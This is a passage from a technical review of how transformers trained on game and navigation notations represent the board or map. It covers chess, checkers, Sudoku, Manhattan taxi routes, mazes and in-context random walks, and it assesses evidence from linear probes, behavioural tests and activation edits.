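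Davis and colleagues also compared the model's activations for games that reached the same board through different moves. These activations were more alike than those for randomly chosen positions, by 0.04 in cosine similarity before the first layer and by 0.70 after the last. This suggests that the model increasingly represents the position rather than the moves that led to it. But games that reach the same board also tend to share most of their moves and to be at a similar stage, which could account for part of the similarity. A stricter comparison would use games of equal length that contain nearly the same moves but end with different boards.

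### Adding piece types to UCI

The experiment by Toshniwal and colleagues comes closest to changing only one feature of the notation. In training, they added the moving piece's letter before randomly chosen UCI moves, so `g1f3` might appear as `N g1 f3` in one game and `g1 f3` in another. The letters add no information about the game, because the earlier moves already determine which piece is on g1, but where a letter appears, the model doesn't have to infer the piece from those moves.

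Adding piece letters at random in training also let the researchers test the model without a probe. If a prompt ends with the starting square `f1`, the model should continue with a square that the piece on f1 can reach. If it ends with `B`, the next token should be a square that holds one of the player's bishops. A model trained without any letters would not have learned to connect `B` with bishops.

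Piece letters helped when training games were scarce but not when the model had 200,000 of them. Models trained on millions of games should therefore gain little from the piece letters in PGN, at least in making legal moves. Toshniwal and colleagues tested predictions rather than activations, so their results don't show whether the letters make piece types easier to read with a linear probe.

The model also did much worse when it could not attend to the whole game. Long-range attention is especially important with UCI, because a rook that has stayed on its starting square for 30 moves does not appear in the recent part of the string. When the rook moves, the model has to identify it from the starting position and the absence of any earlier move from or to that square.

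*Chess-World-Model* trains models to predict the complete game state after every move, which makes the state explicit in the training target instead of the input. If a single linear layer produces that prediction, the board must be linearly decodable from the activations entering that layer in any accurate model, whichever notation the model receives. Success on this benchmark would show that a network can compute the board, but not that predicting moves alone leads it to do so.

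### How the model computes the board

*Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations* (Mei, 2025) proposes an algorithm for how a transformer trained on PGN computes the board, a question that earlier probing studies had left open. PGN poses problems that a list of Othello moves does not. To process `Nf3`, for example, the model has to combine `f` and `3` into one square before it can place the knight there. It must then mark g1 as empty. The string doesn't include g1, so the model has to infer it from where White's knights were before the move.

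The number of layers this takes seems to depend on the network as well as the notation. Karvonen's probes were most accurate at layer 6 in the 8-layer model, but didn't reach a similar accuracy until layer 12 in the 16-layer model. The larger model presumably spread similar work over more layers, or used the extra layers to represent the board slightly more accurately.

Whether a move is legal also depends on relations between pieces, and a linear probe recovers some of these much less accurately. Karvonen and colleagues tested several at the sixth layer, again at the period. The table gives F1 scores.

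| Property | Trained model | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| The player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| The player to move may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| A square is under threat from the opponent | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| Two pieces of one type can reach the same square | 0.72 | 0.13 |
| The player to move has a fork | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| A piece is pinned | 0.67 | 0.00 |

The notation contributes a lot to some high scores. PGN marks a check with `+`, so a model only has to carry that symbol forward to the period. The right to castle correlates with the move number, and the string shows when a player has castled, which helps explain the score of 0.89 with random weights. No symbol marks a fork, in which one piece attacks two others, or a pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king. To detect either, the model has to combine information about several squares.

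Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't seem to represent pins and forks linearly, and that further experiments would have to establish whether it represents them at all. They tested only one layer, so the model might compute them in a later one. The position where the probe reads may matter too. When two pieces of the same type can reach the same square, PGN requires a more specific move, such as `Nbd2` instead of `Nd2`. The model needs to detect this only after it has written `N`, so a probe at the period may be too early to find it.

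Pins are easier to read in at least one other chess model. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* (2026) studied a transformer with 270 million parameters that receives a description of the current board and evaluates moves. A linear probe detected pins much better than three baselines, including one that used the raw board and one that used an untrained network. This model doesn't have to reconstruct the board from moves, so it may have more layers available to represent relations between pieces. But it is also much larger than Karvonen's models and had a different training objective, so serialization may not be the only cause of the difference.

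### Checkers

*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) repeated the character-level approach with checkers. Portable Draughts Notation (PDN) numbers the 32 playable squares and gives the start and end squares of each move, as in `10-15`, but it omits the square of a captured piece. In the game `1. 10-15 22-18 2. 15x22`, the last move jumps from 15 to 22 and removes the piece on 18. In chess, the captured piece nearly always stands on the square that the capturing piece moves to, so the notation includes its square.

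The researchers read activations at the last token before each move, which is a period for the first player and a space for the second. Their linear probes classified each square as mine, yours or empty. In an 8-layer model trained on 22,607 human games, probes on the best layer reached 86.6%, compared with 75.7% for a network with random weights. Unlike Karvonen, they describe one probe per square and layer for both players. This design could test whether the model represents pieces relative to the player to move, but they give no results with colour labels for comparison.

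The small number of games may explain the lower accuracy as much as the hidden captures do. Probes on a second model, trained on 16 million random games, reached a similar 87.2%, but that model rarely produced valid games. One wrong character made a whole game count as invalid, so this result may understate what the model learned. Still, 87% accuracy leaves about four of the 32 squares wrong on an average board, enough to make many moves illegal. Joshi and colleagues did not edit the activations, so it is unclear whether either model uses the partial board that the probes found.

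## Sudoku: rows, columns and boxes instead of cells

A model given a list of Othello or chess moves has to work out part of the board. In the Sudoku strings that Kniazev and Fijalkow used, each token names a cell and its digit, so the string gives the contents of the board directly. A linear probe identifies the digit in a filled cell only about 80% of the time, while probes for whether a digit appears anywhere in a particular row, column or box are almost perfect.

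A Sudoku puzzle is a 9×9 grid divided into nine 3×3 boxes. Some cells start with digits, called clues. The solver fills the rest so that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once. The nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes make 27 groups. A digit is a candidate for an empty cell if it does not yet appear in any of the cell's three groups.

### Training on a solver's steps

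Kniazev and Fijalkow wrote a program that solves Sudoku puzzles step by step and trained a transformer on its output. The program first fills cells that have only one candidate, called naked singles. When there are none left, it looks for hidden singles, digits with only one possible place in a row, column or box. If that fails, it takes a cell with the fewest candidates and guesses. When a guess leads to a contradiction, the program withdraws it and tries another. It makes every free choice at random, so the model can't rely on a fixed order of cells.

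Each string starts with the clues, written as tokens such as `R3C5=9` for a 9 in row 3, column 5. A marker token ends the clues, and the program's placements follow. Other markers show where the program starts a guess, withdraws one or completes the puzzle. Withdrawn placements stay in the string, so the model has to disregard them after a failed guess.

The notation and the architecture come from *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025). An earlier model used three tokens per placement, for the row, the column and the digit. When Giannoulis and colleagues compared the two notations, both models eventually applied the basic rules with high accuracy, but the one using a single token per placement learned faster. Their comparison covers only the models' answers, so it doesn't show whether the notation changes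 what a linear probe can read.

Kniazev and Fijalkow trained their model, which has eight layers and a 576-dimensional residual stream, on 2.7 million puzzles, scoring only its predictions after the clues. On 150,000 new puzzles, it filled 98.4% of cells correctly and solved 97.5% of the puzzles.

### Four kinds of linear probe

All the main probes read activations at the marker that ends the clues. This is the first token at which the model has received the whole puzzle, and its prediction there is the first that counts toward the training loss. The researchers trained four families of probes on the activations after each layer.

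| What the probe predicts | Number of probes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a cell is filled | 81 | almost perfect in the middle layers |
| Which digit a filled cell contains | 81, each with nine answers | about 80% correct at best |
| Whether a digit is a candidate for an empty cell | 729 | almost perfect in the middle layers, much worse in the last |
| Whether a digit is present in a group | 243 | almost perfect from the fourth layer on |

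The model therefore keeps some information about individual cells, including which ones are filled, but a linear probe can't reliably read their contents.

The scores for presence need some caution, because a model could get presence by adding up token vectors. A digit can appear only once in a row, so "5 is present in row 2" is the sum of nine yes-or-no facts, one for each token that could put a 5 there. Before any guesses, presence is therefore a linear function of the clues, as occupied squares are in Othello. But the contents of a cell are an even simpler function of the clues, since a single token gives them, so it is surprising that they are harder to read than presence.

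### A four-by-four example

A smaller puzzle shows how the properties are related. It uses the digits 1 to 4 and has four 2×2 boxes:

```
1 . | 2 .
2 . | 1 .
----+----
. . | . .
. . | . .
```

For a given cell and digit, let $R$, $C$ and $B$ be 1 if the digit is present in the cell's row, column and box, and 0 if it is absent. For an empty cell, the digit is a candidate exactly when it is absent from all three:

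$$R + C + B < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Here is the test for the digit 1 in three empty cells:

| Cell | $R$ | $C$ | $B$ | Sum | Is 1 a candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | no |
| Row 3, column 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Row 3, column 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

A linear probe can apply this test, but it can't compute the exclusive-or that determines disc colour in Othello. If the model stores the three presence features, the probe can read candidates from them even if the model never computes the candidates.

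Presence doesn't determine the digit in a filled cell in the same way. That digit is always present in the cell's row, column and box, so its sum is 3, but other digits can also have a sum of 3. For example, the top left cell contains a 1, so 1 has a sum of 3. But 2 also has a sum of 3, because there is a 2 further along the row and another directly below the cell, in the same column and box.

Swapping the 1s and 2s in the grid changes all four filled cells, but every row, column and box still contains the same digits, and the same cells are filled. No probe, linear or nonlinear, could tell the two boards apart from those facts alone. The swap also leaves the candidates for every empty cell unchanged, so the solver's possible next steps are the same on both boards. A model that predicts only those steps gains nothing by telling the boards apart, and in belief-state theory the two boards share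 a predictive state.

### Where a score of 80% could come from

A probe with access only to presence could still identify many digits by choosing the digit with the highest sum for the cell. This rule is linear, and its accuracy can be roughly estimated. According to OpenML (2022), which hosts a dataset of three million such puzzles, most have between 23 and 26 clues, so about 30% of cells are filled.

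The correct digit always has a sum of 3, so the rule can fail only when another digit ties with it. In the finished solution, every other digit appears once in the cell's row, once in its column and once in its box. Half the time, its place in the box is also in the cell's row or column, so two cells must be clues for it to reach 3. Otherwise, three cells must be clues. If clues are spread evenly, the chance of a tie with any one digit is about

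$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.3^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3^3) \approx 0.06.$$

With eight other digits, there is no tie about 62% of the time. Breaking ties at random brings the overall accuracy to about 80%, the highest the real probes reach.

This match suggests that the cell probes may be detecting little besides group presence, but it could also be a coincidence. A given cell is filled in only about 1,550 of the 5,120 training boards, and a probe with nine possible answers has more than 5,000 weights to learn, so a shortage of examples might also lower the score. Training the probes on many more boards would show whether the score stays near 80%.

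### Directions that add up

The candidate probes give independent evidence that the model organises the board by groups. Suppose the direction for a candidate is the sum of three group directions, all of equal length and at right angles to one another:

$$w_{\text{cell},d} = -(u_{\text{row},d} + u_{\text{column},d} + u_{\text{box},d}).$$

The cosine similarity between two candidate directions for the same digit is then the number of groups the two cells share, divided by three. It should be 0.67 for two cells in the same row and box, and 0.33 for two cells that share only a row.

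These values alone would not show that the model uses groups, because a model that stored every placement along its own direction would produce similar ones. In such a model, a candidate probe would have to check the 20 other cells in the cell's row, column and box. If it weighted them equally, the similarity of two probes would be the number of cells they both check, divided by 20. The table compares the two predictions with the similarities Kniazev and Fijalkow measured at the sixth layer. A band is three boxes side by side, and a stack is three boxes one above another.

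| What the two cells share | Measured | Group directions | Separate placements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row and box | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Column and box | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Row only | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Column only | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Box only | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Band, but no group | 0.06 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Stack, but no group | 0.05 | 0 | 0.30 |
| None of these | −0.02 | 0 | 0.10 |

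The two hypotheses differ mainly for cells that are in the same band or stack but share no group, and the measurements for those cells are much closer to the group prediction. Both predictions are idealised, since a real probe may not weight its inputs equally and 729 directions can't all be at right angles in 576 dimensions. But the gap between 0.05 and 0.30 is large. At the third layer, the similarity for cells in the same stack was still 0.24, so the group structure seems to become cleaner over the next few layers.

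The output layer's vectors for scoring placements have a related structure. The vectors for two placements of the same digit in the same row have a similarity of 0.20 if the placements are in different boxes and about 0.36 if they share a box. For unrelated placements, the similarity is close to zero. Because the tokens are fused, the model must have learned these relations from how the solver uses the tokens.

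### How the model reaches a placement

Some attention heads in the middle layers each attend mostly to one region of the grid. At the marker that ends the clues, one head in the fourth layer attends mostly to clues in columns 4 to 6. If a digit is already in one of these columns, the head lowers the scores for placing that digit anywhere in that column and slightly raises them in the other two. If the digit is absent from a column, the head raises its scores throughout that column. Other heads do the same for rows and boxes.

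Kniazev and Fijalkow tested three such heads by replacing each one's output with its average over 1,280 puzzles. This raised the scores of illegal placements in the head's own region by 0.94 to 1.69 and slightly lowered them in comparable regions elsewhere. Each head therefore helps enforce the rules in its own region.

Cells become important again in the last layer. Its MLP contains 91 neurons that each respond when a particular cell has exactly one candidate left, and every cell has at least one such neuron. An active neuron adds about 3 points to the scores of all nine digits in its cell and almost nothing to other cells, which raises the whole cell relative to the others. The earlier layers work out which digit fits, and in 98.8% of cases the correct one already has the highest score in the cell.

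Disabling the neurons for the cell the model was about to fill lowered the probability of the correct placement by 0.59 on average. The probability of correctly filling another naked single on the same board barely changed. The model therefore uses information about individual cells to select its next placement, but it computes that information from what it represents about rows, columns and boxes.

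To test whether the model uses the group directions, Kniazev and Fijalkow edited the direction for one group and the digit the model was about to place there, so that the digit would no longer seem available. This changed the model's top prediction in more than 99% of cases at most layers. Edits in the middle of the network lowered the score of the original placement from 16.8 to −7.9.

However, the edit also worked outside the middle layers. At the earliest point tested, where group presence is not yet fully readable, it still changed the top prediction in 98.7% of cases. An edit this strong might change the prediction even along a less meaningful direction. The new prediction was a valid placement on the original board in 60–76% of cases, depending on the layer, so the edits usually redirected the model without making it fail outright. Comparing them with random edits of the same length,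 as Davis and colleagues did in chess, would make the result more convincing. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they used only one editing method.

In one puzzle, only an 8 could go in row 2, column 6, and the model gave that placement a probability of nearly 1. After an edit to the direction for "8 in row 2", the model predicted other digits in the same cell, although none of them was legal there. Edits for the column and the box had the same effect. The edits changed the predicted digit but not the predicted cell, which fits the division of labour in the last layer.

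### The same directions later in the string

Kniazev and Fijalkow also applied the group probes, without retraining, to every later token of the solution. The probes from the fourth to seventh layers still nearly always scored a digit that was available in a group higher than one that was not, but the probabilities they assigned became less accurate as the grid filled up.

The ranking depends only on a probe's direction, while the probabilities also depend on the constant it adds. About 40% of digits are candidates at the end of the clues, but only about 10% are 30 steps later, so a constant that suits the first point is wrong for the second. The model therefore seems to use the same directions throughout, and only the probe's threshold needs to change.

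Failed guesses may be an exception. In one example, the model guessed a 5 in row 6, column 7, reached a contradiction and withdrew the guess. Column 7 no longer contained a 5, but at the marker that opened the next guess, the probe indicated that 5 was unavailable there. As soon as the model had guessed a 1 in that cell instead, the probe indicated that 5 was available again. The direction may therefore represent the digits the model should rule out next, which are usually but not always the digits present. A single example can't establish this, but probes at the end of the clues could never detect the difference.

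### Rules, width or attention

Kniazev and Fijalkow attribute the group structure to the rules of Sudoku. Whether a placement is legal depends on which cells are empty and which digits each group contains, and linear probes can read both. The model doesn't also need the exact location of each digit within its groups. In Othello, where a legal move depends on who owns each disc along a line, the model represents the board square by square.

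*Learning to Solve Constraint Satisfaction Problems with Recurrent Transformer* (2023) describes a network that takes Sudoku in a different notation, compares all 81 cells with one another and learns from pairs of puzzles and solutions. Its attention also came to follow rows, columns and boxes, in separate heads when it had at least three. Attention patterns don't show what a probe could read, but two such different inputs are unlikely to lead to the same grouping by accident.

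The notation may still affect how well a model learns each group. *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles* describes a model of the same size that receives the row, column and digit as three tokens. For every empty cell, the digits with the highest output scores overlapped with the solver's candidates by 93% when 35 cells were full and by 99% when 75 were. But the model missed cells that were easy to fill because of their box more often than cells that were easy because of their row or column. The researchers suggest that this is because rows and columns have their own tokens but boxes don't. With fused tokens, no group has its own token, and boxes have the same weight as rows and columns in the candidate directions. Group probes on the three-token model could show whether presence in a box is harder to read there.

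Another possible explanation is the width of the residual stream. There are 729 combinations of cell and digit but only 576 dimensions, so the model can't give every combination a direction at right angles to all the others. The 243 group features fit easily because some follow from others, so they need only 189 dimensions. For example, the three rows of a band contain as many 5s as its three boxes. Sudoku is therefore a better candidate than Othello for the shortage that Garg and colleagues describe, in which a model stores more features than a linear probe can separate.

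However, the shortage is too mild to explain the failure by itself, because only about 24 of the 729 combinations are present on a typical starting board. Suppose the model gave each combination a random direction of length 1 and added up those on the board. A probe along the correct direction would read about 1, a probe for a wrong digit would read about 0, and each reading would vary by about

$$\sqrt{24/576} \approx 0.2.$$

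Such probes would identify the digit in a filled cell more than 99% of the time. Even if 189 dimensions were reserved for the group features, the remaining 387 would be enough for about 98% accuracy. The width of the stream therefore doesn't force this model to drop the contents of cells, though a narrow stream may make a model more likely to drop unneeded information.

Training the same model at several widths would test this. If the cell probes stayed at 80% in a Sudoku model with 1,152 dimensions, width would be a very unlikely explanation. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025) reports that width matters in a simple sorting task, but sorting has no equivalent of the choice between cells and groups.

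Cell contents might also be missing at the read position because the model can leave them at each clue's own token and use attention to look them up later. This can't be the whole explanation, since the model could look up group presence from the clues in the same way. The difference is that the model needs group presence at the marker to choose the first placement.

Ending some strings with a question about the contents of a random cell could separate the effect of attention from that of the rules. The contents would then matter for future tokens, but the model could still use attention to look them up when asked. If cell probes at the end of the clues improved, that would mean the contents had been missing because the model had no use for them. If the probes stayed at 80% and the model answered correctly, attention would be enough to explain why the contents were missing.

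### What a nonlinear probe would show

No one appears to have published a nonlinear probe for cell contents in this model, so it is unknown whether the missing 20% is absent at the read position or stored there only in a nonlinear form. The closest work, *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), probed a different solver's internal states for, among other things, the correctness of each Sudoku cell and violations of the row, column and box rules. It also found that two-layer nonlinear probes could read some information about paths in mazes more easily than linear probes could. This makes a nonlinear code plausible in general but is weak evidence about a model trained on lists of placements.

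Even a high score from a nonlinear cell probe would be ambiguous, because the group features and the filled cells together often determine what a cell contains. Suppose 1 and 2 tie for a cell, and the only other filled cell in the row is in a column with no 2. That other cell must contain the 1, so the probe could compute that the first cell contains the 2 even if the model had not stored the answer. A fair baseline would give the same kind of probe the true group features and filled cells as its input. Only a higher score on the model's activations would indicate that they contain more information about the cells.

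Swapping digits, as in the four-by-four example, would be a stricter test. On a full-sized grid, an experimenter could choose puzzles with four clues at the corners of a rectangle that spans two boxes, with one digit at two opposite corners and a second digit at the other two, and then exchange the digits. Every row, column and box would keep the same digits, and the remaining cells would have the same solution. If a nonlinear probe could tell the original from the swapped version on new puzzles, the model would have to be storing cell contents at the marker. If no probe could, even with plenty of training data, the model would most likely have discarded them there.

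## Street routes and mazes

Othello, chess and Sudoku boards never change shape, so a string only has to record what happens on them. In a city or a maze, the connections between places are also part of the world. A string can list these connections, or it can record only journeys and leave the model to infer the connections from them.

Take a two-way street with four intersections, numbered 1 to 4 from west to east. Here it is in three notations:

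| Serialization | String | Explicit in the string | Needs computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | `1 4 E E E end` | start, destination, every turn | current intersection, all connections |
| Edge list | `3-4 ; 1-2 ; 3-2 ;` | every connection | any route longer than one step |
| Random walk | `2 3 4 3 2 1` | current intersection, connections used so far | unused connections, overall layout |

The experiments below also differ in whether the map stays the same. The taxi routes all come from one city, so a model can store the streets in its weights and use its activations to track where the taxi is. Each maze string describes a new maze, so the model has to represent the maze in its activations. The random walks also use a new map each time, but the model reading them had no training on the task.

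### Taxi rides as lists of turns

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned taxi rides in Manhattan into strings. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each string gives the origin, the destination, a series of compass directions such as `N` or `SW`, and an end token, but not the intersections in between.

They built three training sets in this notation. One contains 2.9 million shortest paths. Another contains 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, for which they varied the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third contains 91 million random walks. Its strings still list turns, unlike the random-walk notation in the table above.

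All three models nearly always predicted a legal next turn. The shortest-paths model also found the shortest route for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. A linear probe on the last layer identified the current intersection 91% of the time in the shortest-paths model, 92% in the noisy model and 99% in the random-walks model, compared with 10% in an untrained network. By the usual standards of probing, all three models track the taxi's position.

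### Testing the map by its consequences

Vafa and colleagues then tested the models' behaviour without using their activations. On the four-intersection street, the routes `1 4 E E W` and `1 4 E W E` both end at intersection 2 with 4 as the destination, so the same continuations are legal after each. The compression test checks whether a model also allows the same continuations after both routes. It samples 30 continuations after one route, and the pair fails if any token in them has a probability of 0.01 or less after the other.

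The distinction test compares routes that end at different intersections. Intersections 2 and 3 both allow `E` and `W`, so a model could confuse them and still predict a legal next turn. But `E E` is legal from 2 and goes past the end of the street from 3. Recall is the share of such distinguishing continuations that the model accepts after one route and rejects after the other. Precision is the share of the distinctions the model makes that are correct on the real map.

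| Training routes | Position probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walks model distinguishes places almost perfectly but fails the compression test half the time. It scores 100% when the test covers only the next turn, so its errors appear later in the continuations.

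The researchers also tested the models with detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one. The table gives the percentage of rides that remained valid.

| Probability of a detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

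Vafa and colleagues drew a map from each model's routes, adding a false street wherever a route made an illegal turn. Even the random-walks model's map had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over others. When they added random errors to real routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the resulting map stayed much closer to Manhattan, so random errors alone don't explain the model's map.

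### How a position can be readable and the map wrong

A position probe learns to match activations to the names of intersections, and those names come from the experimenter's map. The probe doesn't test whether the model has the right streets leading out of each intersection. It can also ignore differences that affect the model's predictions. Suppose the activation after a route is

$$h = p_v + r,$$

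where $p_v$ depends only on the current intersection $v$ and $r$ depends on how the taxi got there. If $r$ is small along the probe's directions, the probe will name the same intersection after both routes. But later layers receive all of $h$, so $r$ can still make them predict different turns.

The probe and the behavioural tests also use different routes. The compression test builds its routes from random walks, which are rare in the training data of a model trained on shortest paths. Detours also produce routes that differ from that model's training data.

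Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walks model's activations to find out whether its map was really wrong. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations when a taxi was there and subtracted the overall average to get a direction. At layer 18 of 48, they could use these directions to identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy on new rides. The position was correct after both routes in all 146 pairs they examined from the compression test, including the 94 pairs that failed the test.

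They also tested whether the model uses these directions. They placed a taxi one turn from its goal, then edited the model's activations as if the taxi were at another intersection, where reaching the goal required a different turn. The model chose the new turn in 93% of cases, compared with 0% without the edit and 8% with random intersection directions. Edits along a trained linear probe's directions succeeded at most 59% of the time, although the probe identified positions with 98% accuracy, so directions that are good for reading a property are not always good for changing it.

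The streets were harder to recover than position. When the researchers inserted an intersection's direction into a neutral prompt and followed it with a turn, the direction that grew most was that of the correct next intersection for 76.6% of streets. Linear probes predicted the next intersection from ordinary rides with 89.2% accuracy, even for starting intersections left out of the probes' training data. Beckmann and colleagues call the internal map highly faithful, and these results show that it contains most of the streets.

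They attribute the failures to the model losing track of the taxi's location, even though its map is mostly correct. The directions for 4,516 intersections share a 1,600-dimensional residual stream, and most of their variation fits into 244 dimensions, so they overlap. Linear decoding can still work because a taxi is at only one intersection at a time, whereas a Sudoku grid has many filled cells at once. But when the signal for the true intersection weakens, an overlapping direction can become stronger and lead to an illegal turn. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions, so many of these mix-ups still result in legal turns.

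The signal weakens most when a taxi has made at least 60 turns and is still at least 20 turns from its goal. Such states make up 0.1% of ordinary rides but 5.4% of the rides in a test like the one behind the reconstructed map, where they account for 57% of the illegal turns. The same problem affects the compression test. Moving the goal further away without changing the two routes lowered the score from 0.98 to 0.17, though the position after both routes was still correct 99.8% of the time.

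The test is so strict that even rare errors greatly lower the pass rate. Thirty continuations of 50 turns each give a pair 1,500 chances to fail. If each turn had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of falling below the threshold, a pair would pass only about 22% of the time.

But weak position signals don't explain everything, since adding the correct intersection's direction after every turn raised the compression score only from 0.52 to 0.69. The defence also applies only to the random-walks model. The models trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths seem to lack both a reliable map and a reliable way to use one. In these models, the same method identified just 13% and 17% of intersections with 90% accuracy, and street probes were right 24% and 12% of the time.

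All three models received the same notation, so the choice of routes had a large effect on what was linearly decodable. The noisy-paths and random-walks models are also the same size, so size doesn't explain their difference. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where a model trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and one trained on championship games scored 0.00. Random routes and games contain far more ways to reach the same state than shortest paths and skilled play do.

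The training objective also matters. Beckmann and colleagues compared two smaller random-walks models and found that Teoh and colleagues' objective, which also predicts the next internal state, raised street-probe accuracy from 82% to 95%. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that training on several future tokens at once improved compression and resistance to detours on the shortest-paths data.

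Because each token gives only a turn, the model has to carry its position forward. When Beckmann and colleagues erased position information from all earlier tokens, they could identify the current intersection only 15% of the time on rides of 27 to 34 turns. Accuracy returned to 92% when they kept that information in the six tokens just before the current one. A linear readout of the directions that represent intersections recovers latitude and longitude. The model also stores the direction to the goal as an angle in a two-dimensional plane. Removing this plane left more than 99% of turns legal, but the share of distant goals the model reached fell from 94% to 23%.

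### Mazes as lists of connections

An edge list makes every connection explicit but scatters the maze across many tokens. Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained small transformers on strings like this:

`(1,2) ↔ (1,3) ; (4,0) ↔ (3,0) ; ...`

Each cell has its own token. The sequence lists the connections between cells in random order, then the start, the target, a marker that opens the path, and the cells along the shortest path.

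The researchers trained linear probes on activations at the path marker, the last token before the model makes its first move. For each of the four sides of every cell, a probe predicted whether there was a wall. In their best model, which has 12 layers, the probes worked best at layer 2. Across a range of trained models, the most successful sets of probes exceeded 90% accuracy.

That figure should be compared with a baseline, because the outer walls are always present. A 6×6 maze with no loops and every cell reachable has 35 connections among its 60 pairs of neighbouring cells. Guessing "wall" at the outer edge and "open" everywhere else would therefore be right for 94 of the 144 cell sides, or 65%. The probes did much better than this. In the best model, their accuracy rose most at the stages of training when the model's maze-solving also improved fastest.

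Counting tokens can't produce this result, because in a 2×2 block of cells, two horizontal connections use the same four cell tokens as two vertical ones. To tell these two mazes apart, a model has to pair the cells in each connection before it combines the connections.

*Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) found that this happens in the first layer of two similar models, where some attention heads attend from each semicolon to the two cells before it. The semicolon therefore holds a representation of the whole connection, which later layers can use. This would also explain why the wall probes in the earlier study worked best at layer 2, because one layer can form the connections and the next can gather them at the path marker. *Spectral Journey* (2025) also studied edges in a shortest-path model and found that those close together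 in the graph tended to have similar activations at the control token following each edge.

Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations after the first layer, then used decision trees to find the features that indicated whether a given connection was present at a semicolon. Their two models differed in how they encoded the position of each token. The model with rotary encoding, which represents positions relative to one another, had one feature for each connection. The other model, which learned a vector for each position, used two features, one specific to the connection and a general one for semicolons. They had only one model of each kind, so the difference in features could have other causes than the encoding.

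The interventions changed the model's representation of the maze but not the input string. To add a connection, the researchers switched on its feature at every semicolon, and to remove one, they set its feature to zero. The models often produced paths that used connections present only in their activations. Adding connections worked better than removing them, perhaps because the original cell tokens remain in the string and later layers can still use them. Spies and colleagues suggest instead that the models rely more on evidence that a connection is present than on evidence that it is absent.

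In the model with learned positions, adding a connection worked 35% of the time, even though the model failed on strings that actually contained more connections than its training mazes. Its limit therefore came at least partly from string length, not from the number of connections it could represent. Every removal failed in this model, but this is uninformative because the unedited mazes were already too long for it.

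Earlier attempts to edit models' maze representations along linear probe directions failed. Spies and colleagues attribute this to the two-feature code, because editing along a probe's direction would also disturb the general semicolon feature.

However, models don't seem to need a linear representation of a maze to solve it. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found that some models did well without one, though the best models had one. They also trained a smaller model on corridors without forks, where following the only path is nearly always enough, and found that it had no clear linear representation of the maze. Either the easier task or the model's smaller size could explain this.

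### A grid from a random walk

A random walk names the current place at every step, so researchers test whether the model represents the layout rather than the position. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "sand", on a 4×4 grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, a random walk across the grid without training it further. After a few hundred words, the model increasingly predicted neighbours of the current word.

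To look for the grid, they averaged the activations for each word over the last 50 tokens and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. In a late layer, the first two components arranged the 16 averages in a recognisable grid. Unlike a linear probe, this method receives no labels for the words' positions in the grid. But because it uses averages over many occurrences, it doesn't show whether the grid can be read from the activation at a single token.

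Park and colleagues also measured the Dirichlet energy, which is low when neighbouring places have similar vectors:

$$E = \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j \rVert^2.$$

The energy fell as the walk grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They took this as evidence that the model first works out the layout and then uses it to predict.

When the days of the week were placed on a ring in a shuffled order, the usual weekly circle remained in the first two components and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, so a probe that used only the first two would have missed the new ring.

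*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a pair of attention mechanisms that repeats earlier sequences. If "bird" followed "apple" before, the circuit predicts "bird" after the next "apple". In a random walk, this prediction is always a legal move. The first mechanism consists of heads that copy information from the previous token, which in a walk is always a neighbour on the grid, so each word's vector, averaged over many visits, becomes a mixture of the word and its neighbours.

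The four-intersection street shows how this produces a map. Start with four unrelated vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, and add to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. The squared distances change as follows:

| Distance along the street | Before mixing | After mixing |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 2 | 0.5 or 1 |
| Two blocks | 2 | 2.5 |
| Three blocks | 2 | 4 |

The vectors now reflect the order of the street. The Dirichlet energy falls from 6 to 2, while the sum of all six squared distances falls only from 12 to 11. Arditi did the same calculation with random vectors for the 4×4 grid, and the grid appeared after just one round of mixing.

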